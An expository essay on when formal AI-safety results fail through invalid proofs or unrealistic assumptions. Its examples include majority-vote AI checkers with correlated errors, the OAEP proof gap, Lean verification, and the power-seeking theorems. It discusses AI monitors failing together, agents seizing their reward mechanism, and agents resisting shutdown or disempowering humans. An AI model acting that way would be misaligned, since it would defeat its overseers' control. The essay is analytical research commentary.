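# Invalid proofs and unrealistic assumptions: two grounds for rejecting formal results about AI safety

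## What a formal result about AI safety asserts

A formal result about AI safety is a theorem, with its proof, about a mathematical model of an AI system. Researchers want such results because testers who find no failure may have missed one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation and whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release. A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. But it covers the inputs of the mathematical model, so a critic can challenge either the reasoning from the model to the conclusion or the match between the model and the system that people build and deploy.

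Many of these results are guarantees, which state that a system is safe, or that it fails with at most a stated probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority, meaning the attempt to build systems that are certain to meet their specification, or that meet it with a known probability. Other results are predictions of danger, which state that a certain kind of system will do harm. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical work by Cohen and others on an agent that learns from human feedback and takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, instead of doing what the humans want. Still others are impossibility theorems, which state that no method can do a certain job. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), describes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that,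 without further assumptions, an observer cannot recover both an agent's goals and its picture of the world from its behaviour, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour.

A theorem about AI safety, whether encouraging or discouraging, is a conditional: if the assumptions hold, then the conclusion holds. The proof derives the conclusion from the assumptions, so it establishes the whole conditional but not the conclusion by itself.

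Jury theorems, which concern groups that decide by voting, are explicitly conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives their general form: for a given type of choice and voting procedure, if certain premises about the individuals hold, then the quality of the group's decisions depends on its size in a certain way. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the earliest jury theorem in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches one. Someone who reports only that large groups are almost always right leaves out these conditions and claims more than Condorcet proved.

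An assumption is anything that the theorem takes as given. Some assumptions are listed as premises, while others are built into the definitions or the model (the mathematical stand-in for the real system), where readers can easily miss them. For example, using a model in which an agent has three possible actions means assuming that there is no fourth. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a "world model" describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the guarantee holds relative to that description. They grant that the description may be wrong, but reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the real world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, so an objection has to name an assumption and say why it is false, not just point out that the theorem has assumptions.

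### Valid and sound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is not sound, since toasters are not made of gold.

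An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example: every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives there; therefore he is a pope. All three statements were true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because it has the same form as "all basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball". A valid argument with false premises can also have a true conclusion. Refuting a safety proof therefore removes a reason to think the system is safe, but does not show that it is unsafe.

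A correct proof shows that a formal result is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The result is sound only if those assumptions are also true of the system. (Mathematical logic also gives both words technical senses, which apply to single formulas and to whole systems of axioms, but this section uses the ordinary senses.) A result is invalid if its conclusion does not follow even when every assumption is granted.

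People sometimes call this property of a proof its "internal validity", which can mislead readers trained in experimental research, where the phrase has an older and different meaning. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, use internal validity for the question of whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. They use external validity for the question of which other populations, settings and measurements the effect generalises to. A theorem has no treatment or subjects, and it applies wherever its assumptions hold rather than by extending what happened in one place to another. It establishes nothing where they fail. Both senses of validity are relevant when a number in a theorem comes from an experiment. A researcher might measure an error rate of 1% in a flawless study and use it in a flawless proof, but the result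 could still mislead if the rate is higher where the system runs. The theorem would then have a false assumption because of what Campbell and Stanley would call a failure of external validity.

### Three checkers and a vote

Suppose an AI system proposes actions and three checkers, which might be people or other AI models, vote on whether each action is safe. An action goes ahead if at least two of them approve it. Each checker wrongly approves a bad action with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent. How often does a bad action get through?

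It gets through if exactly two checkers err, or if all three do. Take the case in which the first two err and the third does not. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099. There are three ways to choose the checker that gets it right, which gives 0.000297. The chance that all three err is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. The two cases cannot happen together, so the probabilities add:

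3(0.01²)(0.99) + 0.01³ = 0.000298

A single checker lets through one bad action in 100, and the vote lets through about one in 3,400. If each checker has error rate p, the vote's error rate is 3p² − 2p³, which is smaller than p when p is between zero and one half. Above one half, voting increases the error rate, which is why Condorcet assumed that voters are more often right than wrong.

This theorem is small but useful. Computer engineers have long used the same two-out-of-three vote to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, a method Lyons and Vanderkulk describe in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and fail independently, then they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². One of their examples is an ensemble of models that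 detects malicious inputs.

The usual statement of the checker result mentions the error rate, the independence and the majority rule. Anyone who wants to rely on the number 0.000298 in practice needs rather more than that:

1. There are three checkers, and each either approves an action or rejects it.
2. Every action is either bad or acceptable, and "bad" in the model means what the designers mean by it.
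3. Each checker approves a bad action with probability 0.01, in use as well as in whatever trial produced the figure.
4. The errors are independent: knowing how some of the checkers voted on a bad action tells one nothing about how the others voted.
5. The votes reach the count unaltered, the count is correct, and the system obeys it.
6. The action that the system performs is the action that the checkers saw.
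7. The bad action comes up for a vote once. Over 10,000 separate bad actions one should expect about three approvals.
8. No checker wants the bad action approved.

Honesty, the last of these, is an odd assumption because the algebra contains nothing about what a checker wants. The assumption lies in treating the error rate of 0.01 as fixed, which is reasonable for a checker that makes occasional slips but not for one that chooses when to fail. The formula also assumes a correct count without stating it, since "at least two approve" and "the action goes ahead" are treated as the same event. In hardware these events can differ because the voting circuit can fail, and Lyons and Vanderkulk assess the effect of imperfect voting circuits.

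The theorem needs a stronger independence assumption than that the checkers do not influence one another. Suppose that nine in ten bad actions are so blatant that no checker ever approves them, and that each checker errs with probability 0.1 on the remaining tenth. Each checker's overall error rate is still 0.01. Suppose too that the checkers have no common training, do not communicate, and err independently on any given action. The chance that a majority approves a bad action is now 0.1 × (3(0.1²)(0.9) + 0.1³) = 0.0028, more than nine times the earlier figure, because the checkers' errors all fall on the same difficult tenth of actions.

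### Two questions for a critic

A critic can ask whether 0.000298 follows from the assumptions, and whether the assumptions are true of the proposed checkers. The two questions need different kinds of evidence, and answering one does not answer the other.

For AI checkers, there is strong evidence for the objection that errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on judging which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, the judges were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake together at 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. With an error rate of 8% for each judge, the formula above gives the majority an error rate of about 1.8%. The actual majority was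 wrong 6.7% of the time, only slightly less often than a single judge.

Shared difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items about how one sentence bears on another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The panel scored 72%, while simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes scored roughly 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when graded more finely. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Neither experiment had models approving or blocking actions, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety checkers, but anyone who assumes independence for such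 a panel now needs to justify it.

The correlated errors do not make the proof invalid. Every step of the derivation is still correct, so a defender of the result cannot answer the objection by checking the proof again or by having a computer check it.

One can also replace an unrealistic assumption and prove a new result. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, do this for committees that approve or reject proposals. In their model, each member's vote depends partly on a hidden factor common to all members and partly on chance that is independent for each member. They prove that as members are added, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) rather than zero, where p is each member's error rate, ρ is the correlation between members' hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also measured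 the correlation on four screening tasks and found an average of about 0.6 on bad items between open-weight models of different families. With that correlation and a member error rate of 0.01, the limit is about 0.0013, which is higher than the error rate of a majority of three independent members.

Li and Hai's theorem and the calculation of 0.000298 are both true, because they are conditionals with different assumptions. The dispute is over which assumptions describe the committee at hand. Philosophers have treated Condorcet's theorem in much the same way. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann object to the premises without claiming any error in the algebra. They call the conclusion that huge groups are infallible an artefact of unjustified premises, and they see a tension between assuming that voters are competent and assuming that they are independent.

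Conversely, an error in the derivation, such as a term missing from the sum, would make the proof invalid even if the checkers' errors were independent, and we would learn nothing about the checkers by finding it.

One published result rests on an unrealistic assumption, and a later version that removed the assumption relied on a faulty proof. Levine recounts the first result, a theorem of Barász, Christiano and others about programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and the theorem shows that two FairBots do cooperate. The proof is short and correct, but FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real computer can do. In 2019 Andrew Critch published the later version, which limits the length of the search. Seven years later, in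 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the theorem on which Critch's version relies. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a machine-checked proof.

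## Showing that a result is invalid on its own terms

A critic can show that a result is invalid on its own terms without studying any real system. The critic may find a line of the proof that does not follow from the lines before it, or a counterexample, a case that meets every premise but not the conclusion. A term may also change its meaning between premise and conclusion, or the premises may contradict each other. These last two faults are easier to miss because each line can look right by itself.

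### Faulty proofs about the three checkers

Suppose someone analyses the three checkers' vote like this. A bad action goes ahead only if all three err. Their errors are independent, so the probability that this happens is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The multiplication is correct, but the opening claim is false. If the first two checkers approve a bad action and the third rejects it, the action has two approvals and goes ahead. This can happen even when all the assumptions hold, with honest checkers, independent errors and an accurate count. The true probability is 0.000298, 298 times the claimed figure.

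Here the conclusion is false as well as unproved, but a proof with a false step can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the same argument were for a weaker claim, that the vote lets through fewer than one bad action in 1,000. The proof would still be invalid, but the claim is true, and a short argument proves it. A bad action goes ahead only if some pair of checkers errs together. There are three pairs, and each errs together with probability 0.0001, so the vote fails with probability at most 0.0003.

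A proof can also fail because a term such as "error rate" changes meaning partway through. For example, researchers might run a trial and find that each checker has an error rate of 0.01, meaning that one verdict in 100 is wrong. The proof might then use 0.01 as the probability that a checker approves a bad action. But if one action in 100 is bad, a checker that approves everything also has an error rate of 0.01, and it approves every bad action. So does a committee of three such checkers. The proof is therefore invalid, even though the measurement and the algebra are correct.

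Contradictory premises can also look harmless. A designer who wants diverse checkers might assume both that their errors are independent and that no two of them ever err on the same bad action. These assumptions conflict, although the second sounds like a stronger form of the first. Independence gives each pair a probability of 0.0001 of erring together, while the second assumption makes that probability zero. Multiplying both sides of 0.0001 = 0 by 10,000 gives 1 = 0, from which one can prove that the vote's error rate is any number.

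That argument is valid in the logician's sense, but only because its premises cannot all be true. The theorem therefore applies to no possible system, and a critic can reject it without examining one. An author can rule out this fault by giving one example that satisfies all the premises. For the original theorem, three 100-sided dice are such an example, if each die counts as approving a bad action when it lands on 1.

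### A gap in the security proof for OAEP

Cryptographers spent several years relying on a proof with a gap in it. The proof concerned OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding), a method of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994), built the method on a trapdoor permutation: a function f that anyone can compute but that only someone with a secret can efficiently reverse. RSA is the best-known candidate. Applying f directly to a message can leave parts of the message exposed, so OAEP first scrambles the message x with a random string r, using two hash functions G and H:

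s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a block of zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s, t)

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so applying the same string twice restores the original. The holder of the private key reverses f to get s and t, computes r and then x, and rejects the ciphertext if the block of zeros is missing.

Such a scheme should withstand an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one (the target), and has to guess which message was encrypted. Before and after receiving the target, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing at random. In a weaker version, the "lunchtime" attack, the attacker gets no more decryptions after receiving the target.

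Bellare and Rogaway based their argument for OAEP's security on a property they called plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside it. They proved that OAEP has this property if f is hard to reverse and if G and H behave like perfectly random functions, an idealisation called the random oracle model. They also stated that plaintext awareness implies security against chosen-ciphertext attack. This is plausible, since an attacker who already knows a ciphertext's message learns nothing from its decryption.

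Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that nobody had proved that OAEP resists adaptive attacks. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP has a property he calls PA1, which gives security only against lunchtime attacks. In 1998 they and two colleagues published a stricter definition of plaintext awareness, PA2, and proved that it implies security against adaptive attacks. They described OAEP as plaintext aware too, but did not prove that it satisfies PA2. The proof that OAEP is PA1 and the proof that PA2 schemes are secure were both valid, but they did not together show that OAEP resists adaptive attacks, because they used the same name for different properties.

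The difference matters because an attacker can alter a ciphertext that somebody else made. Write s\*, t\*, r\* and x\* for the values hidden in the target. Shoup's attacker picks some non-zero string Δ and makes a new ciphertext from these values:

s = s\* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros)

t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s)

When the holder of the private key decrypts the new ciphertext, H(s) ⊕ t equals r\*, the random string used in the target. The block of zeros is intact and the message is x\* ⊕ Δ. Because the new ciphertext differs from the target, the attacker may ask for its decryption and then remove Δ to recover x\*. The 1994 argument relies on a simulated decryptor that has no private key and finds each message by searching the hash values that the attacker has looked up. This decryptor would wrongly reject the new ciphertext, because whoever encrypted the target looked up G(r\*) and the attacker never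 did.

The attack requires turning f(s\*, t\*) into f(s, t) without reversing f, which may be impossible for many functions. Shoup described a kind of function for which it is possible. Suppose f₀ is hard to reverse, but anyone can compute f₀(t ⊕ δ) from f₀(t) and δ. Then f(s, t) = (s, f₀(t)) is also hard to reverse, yet OAEP built on it is insecure. The general claim is therefore false if such an f₀ exists. Shoup could not prove that one does, but he proved that one exists in a hypothetical setting where every algorithm can consult a certain extra function. Standard security proofs, which treat the attacker and f as black boxes, would also hold in that setting, so no such proof can derive OAEP's security from the original assumption.

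None of this was an attack on RSA-OAEP, the version in industry standards. Shoup sketched a proof that it is secure in the random oracle model when RSA's public exponent is 3. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2001), then proved the same for every exponent. They replaced the original assumption about f with a stronger one: given f(s, t), it is hard to find even s. Shoup's artificial function does not satisfy this assumption, since its output includes s. For RSA, the stronger assumption follows from the original one, because someone who could recover s from RSA ciphertexts could do so for two related ciphertexts, solve an equation for the missing parts, and so reverse RSA completely.

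The repaired guarantee is quantitatively weaker. If an attacker has advantage ε (a measure, from zero to one, of how far the attacker beats guessing), the proof turns the attack into a method that solves the RSA problem with probability of only about ε²/4. For an advantage of one in 1,000, that probability is about one in four million. Shoup offered a different repair by changing the scheme. His OAEP+ replaces OAEP's zeros with a hash of r and x, so that an attacker who alters the message fails the check. He proved OAEP+ secure under the original assumption about f.

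The original proof was therefore invalid, and its general conclusion may well be false, but the conclusion is true of RSA, the case people cared about most. Shoup remarked that it holds for RSA "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Anyone who had inferred from the gap in the proof that RSA-OAEP was insecure would have been wrong.

Critch's result on programs that read each other's source code is an example from AI safety. The theorem behind it had a gap, which likewise led to a repair rather than a retraction.

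### The dispute over "provable security"

OAEP was one of many schemes that cryptographers called provably secure. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof approach of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of such schemes and often produces misleading papers. There and in later work, they also say that a worrying number of published security proofs, including some by prominent researchers, have turned out to be wrong, and they blame pressure to publish, conference deadlines and hurried refereeing.

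Most of their other complaints would stand even if every proof were correct. A security theorem usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and they object that the problem is often contrived and little studied. In some cases, assuming that the problem is hard amounts to assuming that the protocol is secure, which makes the proof circular. A circular proof is still valid, since a statement follows from itself, so this is an objection to the assumption. They also object that the models leave out methods real attackers use, such as side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces like the time a computation takes.

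In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called the criticism "utterly wrong". He answered the complaint about faulty proofs by saying that mistakes are regrettable but normal in any science, and are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully. He added that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often. He also thinks cryptography needs rigour more than other fields do, because an attacker looks for circumstances the designer did not foresee, where the designer's intuition is a poor guide.

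Goldreich conceded that theorems rest on assumptions but denied that all assumptions are equally doubtful. He argued that it is easier to judge whether a simple problem is hard than whether a complicated system meets a complicated definition of security, so deriving the system's security from the problem's hardness is progress. A complicated definition might even contradict itself. When cryptographers first defined zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, they wondered whether any hard problem had one, because the requirements seemed to conflict. They settled the question by constructing such proofs from the much simpler assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

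Goldreich blamed many failures of "proved" schemes on inadequate definitions. One early definition required only that an attacker be unable to find the secret key, so a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets it. He was also harsher than Koblitz and Menezes about the random oracle assumption, and wanted cryptographers to abandon the model because too many people took security in it as evidence of security in practice. The repaired proof for RSA-OAEP and the proof for OAEP+ both use that model, so they close the logical gap but don't resolve the dispute over the model.

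The two sides also disagreed about artificial counterexamples. Goldreich says that Koblitz and Menezes were reassured when critics of a scheme could produce only contrived ones. He replied that a contrived counterexample is still a counterexample. Both sides seem to have a point about Shoup's function. Though artificial, it was good evidence against the general claim for OAEP, but its artificial feature, showing s openly, was also why the problem did not carry over to RSA.

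Goldreich seems to have the stronger argument about faulty proofs. Shoup found the gap through careful mathematics, and he and others repaired it the same way. But telling researchers to be more careful does not help much when experts have already read a proof and missed the gap.

### What a proof checker establishes

Proof assistants were built for this problem. In Lean, the most prominent of them in recent work, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean would reject any proof that a bad action goes ahead only if all three checkers err, because the proof would have to cover the case in which exactly two do. It would also have exposed the gap in the security argument for OAEP, because PA1 and PA2 would be separate definitions and a proof about one would not count as a proof about the other.

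Until recently, writing such proofs took so much expert labour that few authors did it. AI systems now do most of this labour. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the formal statement matches the original hypothesis, and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Lean itself has had bugs, but the certifiers ran several independent checkers. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times notes in *Why mathematicians must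 rely on machines to check new results*.

Smaller machine-checked proofs are becoming routine. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Lean-checked proofs for 89 published algorithms that make language models run more efficiently. In some of these algorithms, a small model drafts text for a large one to check, which is supposed to leave the large model's output probabilities unchanged. The agents proved this for eight published methods, including five whose papers had claimed it without proof. For work like this, the effort of producing a machine-checked proof is no longer much of a reason to omit one.

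The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, so it cannot detect a statement that differs from what the author meant. Suppose someone writing up the checker theorem in Lean defines "goes ahead" as "all three checkers approve". Lean will then accept 0.000001 as the failure probability, and the proof will be correct, but only for a committee that requires unanimity. A person has to notice that the definition describes the wrong voting rule. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which concerns methods for estimating models of dynamical systems from data, an AI assistant helped to write the Lean code and the human authors reviewed the statements.

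Mistakes in formal statements are common. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty, and the third is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima. Lean could never accept a proof of the false version, but it would accept a proof of the trivial one. In a pilot study for the paper, 19% of the formal statements that a leading AI system produced from graduate-level analysis departed from the original meaning.

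AI systems do not reliably catch these errors when they review their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the mathematics of machine learning, found three false statements in its library that had survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to complete the proofs and kept proposing larger reorganisations of them, until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements. The project now recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat failure to complete a proof as a reason to recheck the statement.

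Human reviewers are fallible too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which evaluates how faithfully AI systems translate theorems into Lean, used Lean to compare rejected translations with ones that human reviewers had accepted. Four of the rejected versions were provably equivalent to accepted versions of the same theorem. In another case, the original theorem was false as written. The accepted version reproduced the error, while the rejected one added the missing condition that made the theorem true. A proof checker cannot decide whether the corrected version is a better translation, because that depends on whether one wants what the author wrote or what the author presumably meant.

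Lean also accepts proofs from contradictory premises. If a theorem assumes that fallible checkers make independent errors that never coincide, Lean will accept a proof of any error rate. Requiring an example that satisfies both conditions would expose the contradiction. Lean also doesn't check whether the premises match the system being built. It will verify a proof that three independent checkers let through a bad action with probability 0.000298, even if the checkers later installed are three copies of the same model.

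## True theorems reported as stronger claims

People can draw a false conclusion from a correct theorem even when all its assumptions are true of the system at hand. In the earlier example of the three checkers, if every assumption holds, 0.000298 is the probability that the committee approves an action, given that the action is bad. Someone might report this as "99.97% of the actions that the committee approves are safe". That claim would be false if 999 of every 1,000 proposed actions were bad and the committee always approved the acceptable one. Per 1,000 proposals, it would approve about 0.3 bad actions and one acceptable action, so about 23% of the actions it approved would be bad.

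An overstated result is a correct theorem that someone reports as showing more than it proves. A critic can find one by granting the proof and the assumptions, then checking whether the reported claim follows. The step from the theorem to the report is an invalid inference, but it lies outside the proof, usually in a title, an abstract or a later citation. This makes it easier to repair, because the author can report the weaker claim or argue separately for the missing step without changing the theorem.

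People have read some theorems as proof that advanced AI will seek power over humans, and others as proof that nobody can make advanced AI safe.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalized part of this idea.

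The theorems are about Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy chooses an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Future rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. When γ is 1, the agent maximises its average reward per step.

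Suppose an agent of this last kind starts at a junction with two moves. "Stop" leads to a single final state, shutdown. "Continue" leads to another junction, where the agent picks one of three other final states. The agent stays in its final state forever, so only that state's reward affects the average. If the four final states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and the optimal policy continues with probability 3/4. If "continue" led to 1,000 final states, the probability of continuing would be 1,000/1,001.

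To get a result that does not depend on any particular distribution, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, a collection they call its orbit. If the final rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states. The 10 lands on shutdown in six of these, so continuing is optimal in the other 18. The same holds for any four different numbers.

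The general proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes stopping strictly better, swapping the reward on shutdown with the reward on one of the other final states makes continuing strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour stopping cannot outnumber those that favour continuing. The argument works whenever the options after one move contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other, and the two sets do not overlap. It proves only that at least half of reward functions favour continuing, although the share in the example is three-quarters.

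"Power" also has a technical meaning here. The power of a state s is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the greatest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction with three options has power of about 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so continuing counts as seeking more power than stopping.

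"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Turner and colleagues, describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the move towards more power is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. The tendency in the title is therefore not true by definition. The paper's theorems concern environments with certain symmetries, a condition the title omits.

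The definition of power does not involve people or any agent other than the one being modelled. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether seeking power in this sense tends to disempower others. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in many real tasks cannot observe everything relevant, and that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

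### Sorting the objections

A reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions argued in an online forum that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. The reader pointed out that the paper deals with one convergent goal, avoiding final states such as shutdown, while Bostrom's thesis covers several. An earlier version had also presented the claim about resources as established by a theorem. Turner replied that he agreed with the advice about citation but thought it no longer needed repeating, since he had carefully hedged the newer version.

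The same reader made a separate objection about realism. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately. If at least one ghost moves at random, a surviving player cannot be certain of reaching any particular final screen, whereas running into a ghost leads to one particular screen for certain. The options after surviving then no longer contain a relabelled copy of dying, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy. Most reward functions may still favour survival in this version of the game, but that would need a different proof.

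The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most systematic case against relying on these theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, begins by separating three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

1. Certain things would help an agent to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
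3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals and that he hopes to be paid every month, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The claim that he wants money is much stronger than the claim that money would be useful to him, and the claim that he would rob a bank for it is much stronger still. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival depends on a claim of the strongest kind.

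He then raises five challenges. The one he calls premise shifting objects only that the theorems are overstated. They are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe is about disempowering humanity. An agent already trying to disempower people would be harder to stop if it resisted shutdown, but resisting shutdown does not show that it would try to disempower them. In the small example, the agent could be doing something useful in all three of the final states that compete with shutdown.

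Designer neutrality is the complaint that the theorems ignore the people who choose the reward function. It can be a charge of overstatement or of an unrealistic assumption, depending on how the result is stated. "Continuing is optimal for 18 of the 24 permutations" is true without any assumption about designers, but concluding from it that a real agent will probably continue is an overstatement, because designers do not pick permutations at random. "The optimal policy continues with probability 3/4" assumes that rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, which is unrealistic for a system that someone has designed. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint. They note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power in bad ways. This may be true, but it does not follow from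 the count of permutations.

The challenge about amorality is similar. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to hurt her. The theorem covers every reward function, including those of moral agents. The problem is treating permutations of an agent's values as values the agent might easily have had.

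Thorstad's wise fool problem is an objection to the model. He argues that the theorems concern agents able to overpower humanity but represent them with simple tools from reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does. As an objection to the agents' reasoning, this seems weaker than it first looks, because finding an optimal policy can take any amount of intelligence. But the model does restrict the form of their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the more precise objection that the theorems assume an agent maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards earned at separate times.

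Thorstad's remaining challenge, threat durability, concerns whether designers could easily remove the danger. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If five such final states replaced shutdown in the small example, there would be eight final states in all, and the optimal policy would enter Dreamland with probability 5/8. The reasoning that led us to expect agents to resist shutdown should now lead us to expect most of them to enter Dreamland. A defender can accept this, in which case the threat has an easy remedy, or reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it gives up the counting argument, because we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number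 of states. The example shows that the result depends on the model's assumption that shutdown is one state among many and that each state could equally well have had any of the rewards.

Thorstad makes similar complaints about an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever the agent gains by doing so, and that an agent that cares about the region up to some limit will strip it if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Both theorems are correct but unsurprising. In their illustration, the agent gives each region a weight, and they concluded that the outcome would be bad for whoever lives in the human region. But the weights are inputs to the model, and if designers gave the human region the largest weight, the same mathematics would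 imply that the agent brings resources in.

In a newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad reduces the challenges to three, keeping premise shifting and threat durability and adding "motivational inertness", the objection that permutations of an agent's values don't affect what it does. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most permutations of its values would make it do something else. A permutation could matter only if slightly different training might have produced it, and the formal model doesn't represent training. Similarly, adding bad actions to a person's list of options increases the number of permutations that favor a bad action, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose one.

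This criticism of what the theorem proves seems right, but Thorstad's case that training will produce decent values is less secure. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence that a model can state such reasons, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do when nobody had asked it a moral question.

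### Retargetability

Some critics objected to the assumption of optimality. Real systems do not find optimal policies, so the tendency to avoid shutdown might be limited to optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption by proving a more general theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

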